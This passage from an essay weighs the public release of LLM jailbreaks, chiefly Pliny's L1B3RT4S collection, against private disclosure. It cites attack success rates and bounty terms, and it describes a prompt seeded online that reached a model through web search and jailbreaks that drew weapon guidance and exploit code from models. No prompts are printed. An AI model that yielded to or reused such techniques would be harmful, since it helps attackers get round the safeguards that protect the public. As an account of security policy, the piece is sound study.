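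The claim that publishing jailbreaks leads to lasting repairs conflicts with the claim that filters are futile. If filters are futile, telling a company about a hole in one achieves little, since another hole will serve just as well. Pliny also said that, to his knowledge, nobody had ever fully patched one of his jailbreaks, which makes it harder to argue that publishing them leads to lasting repairs.

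The two claims are compatible if the prompts are meant as an argument rather than as bug reports. The Latent Space notes present Pliny and John V's position roughly this way. They regard guardrails as "security theater", think it pointless to lock a model down when open-weight rivals are close behind, and want security work to concentrate on the whole system around the model. On that view, a company that responds to one of Pliny's prompts by blocking it has misunderstood the prompt's purpose.

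But "futile" is too strong. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on testing safeguards with most of the leading laboratories, Davies describes the same pattern as AISI. Testers eventually broke every model's safeguards, but only with much more effort. A filter that experts can beat may still stop everyone who gives up after an hour. The point about open-weight rivals is stronger, but it applies only to abilities those models already have. For newer abilities, a filter at least delays misuse.

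The complaint about lost usefulness is well supported. Anthropic acknowledges in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately set the model's classifiers to block requests it knew were likely harmless, with a wider "safety margin" than in any earlier release. But publishing jailbreaks is an indirect remedy, since it helps only people willing to use them and may lead companies to block even more.

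### What a published prompt gives an attacker

Ready-made prompts can save an attacker a lot of work. *JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark for attacks and defences, tested four attacks on Vicuna, an open-weight model that seldom refuses. One automated method succeeded on 80 per cent of harmful requests but needed about 256,000 queries on average. The most popular prompt from Jailbreak Chat, which anyone could copy and paste, succeeded on 90 per cent.

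The same prompt failed on every request to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chao and colleagues think OpenAI had probably patched it because it was so popular, which supports Pliny's argument about repairs to some extent. But an attack that combined a handwritten template with an automated search succeeded on 93 per cent of requests to GPT-3.5 and 78 per cent of those to GPT-4.

For a model that a company hosts, a published prompt is therefore probably most dangerous before the company blocks it. Pliny posted his GPT-4o prompt publicly, so OpenAI learned of it at the same time as anyone who wanted to misuse it. In cybersecurity, researchers have traditionally kept a flaw quiet for a few months while the company repairs it before publishing it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, want AI companies and jailbreakers to adopt that practice. They warn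 that if someone posts a powerful jailbreak on social media, others can use it to collect dangerous information before the patch arrives. They will still have that information after the patch. The delay could matter a lot if the prompt produces instructions for a weapon, though it hardly matters if the prompt produces rude lyrics.

Old techniques also remain useful when combined. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite research in which combinations of simple, public techniques produced tens to hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of request, in two of four frontier models.

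Publishing jailbreaks can itself be part of an attack. When Pliny attacked Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-Max in early 2025, he said that material he had put online through L1B3RT4S reached the model through its web search. The attack produced obscene song lyrics, according to The Stack. This attack by the repository's own author is the clearest reported use of L1B3RT4S against a live model.

### Why some researchers publish anyway

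Chao and colleagues note that academic researchers in their field have hesitated to release working jailbreaks because people might misuse them. They released theirs anyway, after sharing the prompts and results with leading AI companies.

They defend the decision partly by arguing that it adds little danger, since the code for most attacks was already public and anyone can use a search engine to find most of the information requested in their test questions. They also expect publication to help developers, who can train models on known jailbreaks to make them more resistant. Within two months, other researchers, including the team behind Google's Gemini 1.5, were using the benchmark's materials. This shows that there was demand for the materials, but not that any model became safer.

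Researchers seem to have grown less hesitant to publish jailbreaks since then. Hong and colleagues put JailbreakDB, their collection of jailbreaks, on the public site Hugging Face, along with 1,094,122 harmless prompts. The harmless prompts are useful because a classifier trained only on attacks may learn to block ordinary users as well.

L1B3RT4S can add new prompts to such a collection, because Pliny writes for new models, whose developers may not yet have seen them. Chao and colleagues' defence therefore applies only partly to his work. Developers can train on his prompts, and Promptfoo's plugin already uses them for testing. But a template that accepts any question can be used for requests beyond the 100 harmful ones on *JailbreakBench*'s fixed list, and OpenAI apparently had no advance notice of the GPT-4o prompt.

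### Evidence of misuse

No public report appears to trace a crime or an injury to L1B3RT4S. This is only mildly reassuring, because criminals rarely say where they found a prompt, and the companies that could check their records seldom publish such details.

Criminals do use jailbreaks. *Russian Hacker Turns Jailbroken Claude Into Pentest Platform* (Mascellino, 2026) describes a Russian-speaking criminal called Trim, who posted a jailbreak tutorial on a forum on 31 March 2026. By 21 June, Trim was marketing an automated tool that finds weaknesses in websites, built on jailbroken Claude models and a $4 access key from a grey-market reseller. The article, which draws on research by the security company Cato Networks, does not link the tool to L1B3RT4S. Barton-Cooper and Gleave mention a report that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members to jailbreak chatbots for help with explosives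 and attack plans.

Free jailbreaks may also end up in paid products. In IT Brew's *Research on AI jailbreakers reveals where they go to sell their wares*, a researcher at Open Measures says people discover jailbreaks on 4chan, develop them together on Discord and sell them on Telegram. In 2025, The Record reported prices of €60 to €100 a month for criminal chatbots such as WormGPT, which Cato found were adapted from existing models. If free prompts worked reliably for unskilled criminals, few would pay that much. A public library may therefore be more useful to the people who build such products than to their customers. Some sellers are probably bluffing. ZeroFox's *LLM Jailbreak Chatter on the Deep and Dark Web* (2026) found that criminals discuss jailbreaks continuously, but it calls the jailbreaks "alleged".

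GitHub's policy, revised in 2021, lets users post material that has both defensive and offensive uses, including research on exploits, but bars them from using the site to directly support unlawful attacks that cause technical harm. It probably allows a collection like Pliny's, because a file of prompts does nothing until someone uses it elsewhere. The policy is mainly about malicious software, however, and is hard to apply to a prompt whose worst result might be a recipe for a drug. L1B3RT4S was still online in May 2026, but that doesn't mean GitHub had reviewed it.

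### The private route and its terms

A jailbreaker who would rather not publish a jailbreak can sometimes report it to the company, but the terms vary widely. In August 2025 OpenAI held a red-teaming challenge for its GPT-OSS models with $500,000 in prizes, and said it would release a dataset of the validated findings. Keeping them secret would have had little benefit, since OpenAI couldn't patch copies of the models that people had already downloaded.

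Pliny did not take part in Anthropic's jailbreak challenge, which offered $30,000. According to the Latent Space notes, he wanted the data to be open and complained of interface bugs, faulty judging and changing success criteria. The notes include only his side. His group BT6 likewise has a policy of turning down work if it can't publish the data.

Secrecy is also the main complaint about the standing bounty programmes that OpenAI and Anthropic run for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that participants must be accepted, must sign a non-disclosure agreement and are graded on criteria they can't see. Anthropic's terms forbid them to discuss even resolved jailbreaks without its consent, and OpenAI's agreement covers all prompts, answers and findings. It is also unclear whether a participant may warn a second company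 whose model has the same weakness.

The companies have a reason for some secrecy, because a participant who publishes too early could help an attacker. Anthropic has also argued that without paid channels, researchers might sell jailbreaks on the black market. But neither is a reason to stay silent after a jailbreak has been fixed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that the agreements protect the companies' reputations more than the public, and say that many jailbreakers publish on X instead. Both have a stake in this, since Barton-Cooper finds jailbreaks and Gleave runs FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for developers.

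Some other companies may have no working channel for reporting jailbreaks. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI exclude them from their programmes for reporting security flaws. Google says this is because such problems need long-term work across several disciplines, an explanation Barton-Cooper and Gleave dispute. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, one that worked across different kinds of request, and included redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. xAI sent only an automated reply.

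This helps Pliny's case, because responsible disclosure depends on someone reading the report. But immediate publication isn't the only alternative. *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (Longpre and Appel, 2025), a proposal by 34 authors, calls for standard reports, shared infrastructure and protection for outside researchers. That line of work led to FLARE-AI, a tool for sending a single report to several developers. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* describes it as still at the demonstration stage, with only a few organisations receiving reports.

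### The withdrawal of Fable 5

In June 2026 a jailbreak that nobody had posted online had far larger consequences than any of Pliny's. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It also released Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Pliny announced his disputed jailbreak of Fable 5 the next day. On 12 June the US government used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities in real time, so it shut the models off for everyone.

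The jailbreak behind the order came from researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, and no report has attributed it to Pliny. They had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Techdirt relayed a report that Amazon had alerted the government, and Anthropic later confirmed that the order followed a report by Amazon's researchers.

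Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of its concern. The company objected that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would essentially stop new releases if the same standard applied to every developer. It later tested eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5, and found all of them could write the same demonstration. Anthropic was defending its own product, but it also gave the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, the security expert who argued that reported jailbreak prompts of this kind were ordinary defensive requests.

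The government lifted the controls on 30 June. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had confirmed the change. Access returned on 1 July, 19 days after the shutdown. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique more than 99 per cent of the time, but also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. Disclosure had led to a repair, as Pliny argues it should, but the disclosure was private and the repair brought more of the restrictions he dislikes.

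Anthropic also opened a reporting programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Fable 5. It pays nothing, but Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that anyone can take part without signing a non-disclosure agreement, publish after agreeing on the timing with Anthropic, and warn other companies. They attribute these easier terms to the pressure of the suspension, since Anthropic kept its stricter rules for jailbreaks involving weapons of mass destruction.

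Anthropic and several partners then drafted a scale for rating the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks. One of its four scores, "discoverability", is highest if the technique is already public and zero if, for example, a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. Posting a jailbreak can raise its rating even though the model's behaviour hasn't changed. But a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing beyond existing tools gets the lowest rating, however widely it has spread. Under these rules, publishing Pliny's explicit lyrics would be harmless, unlike publishing a prompt that unlocked new hacking abilities.

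On 24 July Pliny said that he was withholding a universal jailbreak, probably meaning one that works across many models, for a disclosure period. He cited the political climate and his fear of "more model bans". This was a marked change from posting the GPT-4o prompt on launch day, but his stated worry was government reaction rather than criminal misuse. If a jailbreak can get a model withdrawn, publishing one may take away the access that Pliny wants to widen. He does not appear to have released the method since, and no laboratory seems to have responded publicly, so outsiders can't tell whether it worked or whether the delay led to a fix.
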